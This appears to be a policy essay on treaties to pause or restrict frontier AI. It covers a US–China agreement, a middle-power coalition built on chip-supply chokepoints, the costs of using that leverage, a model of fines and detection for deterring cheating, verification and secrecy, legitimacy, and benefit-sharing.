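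Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Penalties on outsiders would therefore press other countries to join and also protect the two leading states from being overtaken.

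Denying chips to outsiders also depends on both the United States and China being members. If the United States stayed out, the designer of most AI chips would be beyond the coalition's control. China has its own, smaller chip industry, which could supply other outsiders if China did not join. Together, the two countries could offer trade and technology that most governments would struggle to refuse. Threats of force are also less credible against either of them than against a smaller country, because both have nuclear weapons.

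Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to Taiwan joining the treaty as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive alliance of former rivals against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union formed such an alliance in 1941, after Germany had attacked both. But Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about AI to halt its development.

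### A coalition that middle powers start themselves

A plan published in late 2025 would have middle powers start a treaty without either leading state. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, all members would simultaneously impose harsher penalties, from targeted sanctions to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

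The treaty would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India to join, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. This rule means early members don't have to confront a superpower while their group is weak, but it gives poorer countries strong leverage to demand benefits.

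The coalition's power would come mainly from the chip industry.

| Place | What it could withhold | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | 100% |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | 100% |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing of advanced AI chips by TSMC | 90% |
| Japan | Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing chips | 90% |
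| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | 80% in 2025 |
| EU | Access to its market | About 15% of some American technology companies' sales or users |
| Britain and Canada | Researchers and AI laboratories | No reliable figure |

These advantages would take effect at different speeds. Chip factories could keep using the ASML machines they already have, though they would eventually need parts and servicing. New data centres would run short of memory and finished chips within months. Researchers are the hardest to withhold, because an American company can offer them a visa and a higher salary.

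Chatham House recommends that middle powers with industrial strengths make themselves indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more modest about what they could gain. It argues that they need enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination, and that they should keep valuable partnerships.

### What it would cost to use the chip supply chain

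ASML sold about €28 billion of equipment and services in 2024, roughly 36% of it to China and 16% to the United States. Refusing to sell to either country would put nearly €15 billion a year at risk, equivalent to about 1.3% of Dutch economic output. The loss to Dutch incomes would be smaller because ASML buys many of its parts abroad.

Taiwan would lose far more. TSMC earned about $90 billion in 2024, some 70% of it from North American customers. Cutting them off would put about $63 billion a year at risk, equivalent to about 8% of Taiwan's output. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons. It is therefore among the places least likely to interrupt American AI development, even though it has the most power to do so.

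A leading state could also retaliate. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources developed in California, so the United States could disrupt Dutch production by withholding parts. It could also raise tariffs or restrict access to American models. China controls most rare-earth refining, and it has retaliated against the Netherlands before. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers began running short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

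Critics of the middle-power plan point out that the United States could pressure members one at a time and offer each a reason to defect. The plan's defenders accept this and suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. Such penalties might hold an existing coalition together, but they would also make governments more hesitant to join.

Middle powers have little experience of resisting a leading state in this way. *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested how far they can use their position in practice. Its example is the talks of 2022 to 2024 over restrictions that the United States wanted the Netherlands to place on sales of ASML's older machines to China. The talks show that Dutch controls can hurt China when Washington supports them, but using those controls against Washington would be much harder.

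Forethought discusses a deal in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. It suggests that allies might eventually demand the ability to disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Such a deal could protect middle powers from being cut off, but it would speed up AI development instead of restraining it.

### How fines and detection affect joining

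A coalition must also stop its own members from cheating. Heavy fines might deter them, but an honest company may stay out if inspectors could fine it by mistake. A 2026 model of AI developers uses two conditions to describe this problem.

A developer that joins and obeys gains V, the value of membership, and pays C, the cost of complying. If it secretly breaks the rules, it avoids C and gains E, but spends H on hiding the violation. Inspectors impose a fine F on a cheat with probability p and, by mistake, on an honest member with probability q. A developer that stays outside gets zero.

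Obeying is better than cheating when

(p − q)F > E + C − H,

and joining is better than staying outside when

V − C − qF > 0.

A larger fine helps deter cheating but makes honest developers less willing to join. Raising p also helps deter cheating, and it doesn't affect honest developers' willingness to join. In the model's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, E is 0.35 and H is 0.10, which could be in billions of euros, while p is 50% and q is 6%. The fine must exceed (0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10)/0.44, or 1.02, to deter cheating, and stay below (0.48 − 0.20)/0.06, or 4.67, for an honest developer to join.

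The example assumes that the agreement covers 60% of frontier AI and sets V at 0.8 times that share. The limits depend on this coverage, p and q.

| Case | Fine needed to deter cheating | Fine at which honest developers stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Detection falls to 25% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Coverage falls to 30% | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Coverage 30%, detection 75% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
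| Coverage 30%, mistaken fines 3% | 0.96 | 1.33 |

At 30% coverage, any fine large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest developers out. Better detection or fewer mistaken fines can solve this, so a new coalition should improve its inspections before it raises its penalties.

Detection also costs money, which the model leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes that cost in a model of two rival countries. In its example, compared with an open race, cooperation is worth 1.5 units more to each country and a successful secret breakout is worth 2.2 units more. A 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to deter it. But neither country would find it worth paying for more than 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate inspectors need about seven months to have a 32% chance of catching a violation. If a secret project could succeed sooner, any monitoring strong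 enough to deter it would cost more than it was worth.

### Why a leading AI state would join at all

Outside pressure alone is unlikely to persuade the United States or China to join, since each has more to lose by falling behind the other than from that pressure. The drafts therefore offer leading states control. The MIRI draft gives each a veto, and Trager and colleagues suggest giving countries with the most advanced industries a greater say on the new organisation's board.

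A veto is useful only to a government that wants the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A president who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would see mainly the downsides, which Scher and colleagues say include losing the American lead, forgoing useful future AI and harming industry. Penalties on third countries could reassure a president worried about extinction that stopping would not let another country take the lead, but they could not persuade a president who sees little danger to want a halt.

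The MIRI draft proposes starting with easier steps such as transparency and hotlines, like the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Moving in stages gives leaders time to change their minds, but chips could meanwhile spread to countries that may never join.

### Whether penalties drive development into secrecy

A country that expects sanctions or an airstrike has a reason to hide its work. The bombing of June 2025 damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made what remained harder to monitor.

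Large AI projects are hard to hide for now. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that pace, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years.

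This is the draft's main argument for restricting research as well as chips. A research ban might slow the trend but would be harder to verify than a limit on data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the work. The draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A whistleblower from a laboratory in a non-member country could reveal a project that satellites had missed, but would first have to get out of the country.

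A mild penalty gives a government less reason to hide its AI development than a threat of bombing does. Members could deny chips to every country outside the agreement without proving that any of them was building superintelligence. Military action would require much better evidence, and a mistaken strike could turn other governments against the members.

### Whether a coalition of democracies can be legitimate

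Democracies may find it easier to trust one another's inspections, because journalists and courts can expose a government that cheats. Many of the countries that control the chip supply chain are democracies, so they could begin a treaty without waiting for China.

An agreement that denied China chips while American companies kept building stronger models would look like a trade war in the name of safety. It would also give China more reason to build its own chip industry and coalition. O'Keefe does not settle whether membership should be limited to democracies, but says it should be open to most states willing to follow the rules.

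The certification scheme would judge countries by how well they regulate their companies, so an autocracy could qualify and a democracy could fail. This is a fairer test than a country's form of government. Outsiders would still have little say in the first standards, although board seats for countries without frontier AI are meant to reduce that problem. The MIRI draft instead leaves control with the United States and China, so its membership could not be limited to democracies.

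### Sharing benefits or imposing penalties

For most countries, benefits would probably work better than penalties. Cutting off chip supplies to a country with no frontier AI company could harm its hospitals and universities without preventing any dangerous project. O'Keefe suggests offering subsidised access to AI models, help with adapting them, dedicated computing power, training or cash, and wants the receiving countries to say which they need. MIRI would offer poorer countries technical help and use of the coalition's computing power.

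Benefits cost the coalition more as more countries join, since every new member must receive them, whereas a penalty that persuades countries to join costs little because nobody has to impose it. If countries stay out anyway, the coalition must be willing to pay for imposing the penalty. A group of middle powers may not be able to afford a long trade war with the United States, but it could more easily afford to help fifty countries run existing AI models.

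The form of the benefit matters as much as its value. A country that receives a copy of a model or a shipment of chips can leave the agreement and keep them, and might use them to build something dangerous. If the coalition runs the model in its own data centres and gives the country access over the internet, it can withdraw that access later. This gives the country a continuing reason to obey, but also makes it dependent on the coalition. O'Keefe notes that some in the Global South already think nuclear benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short of their promises. Governments disappointed by those programmes may prefer Chinese models that they can download and keep.
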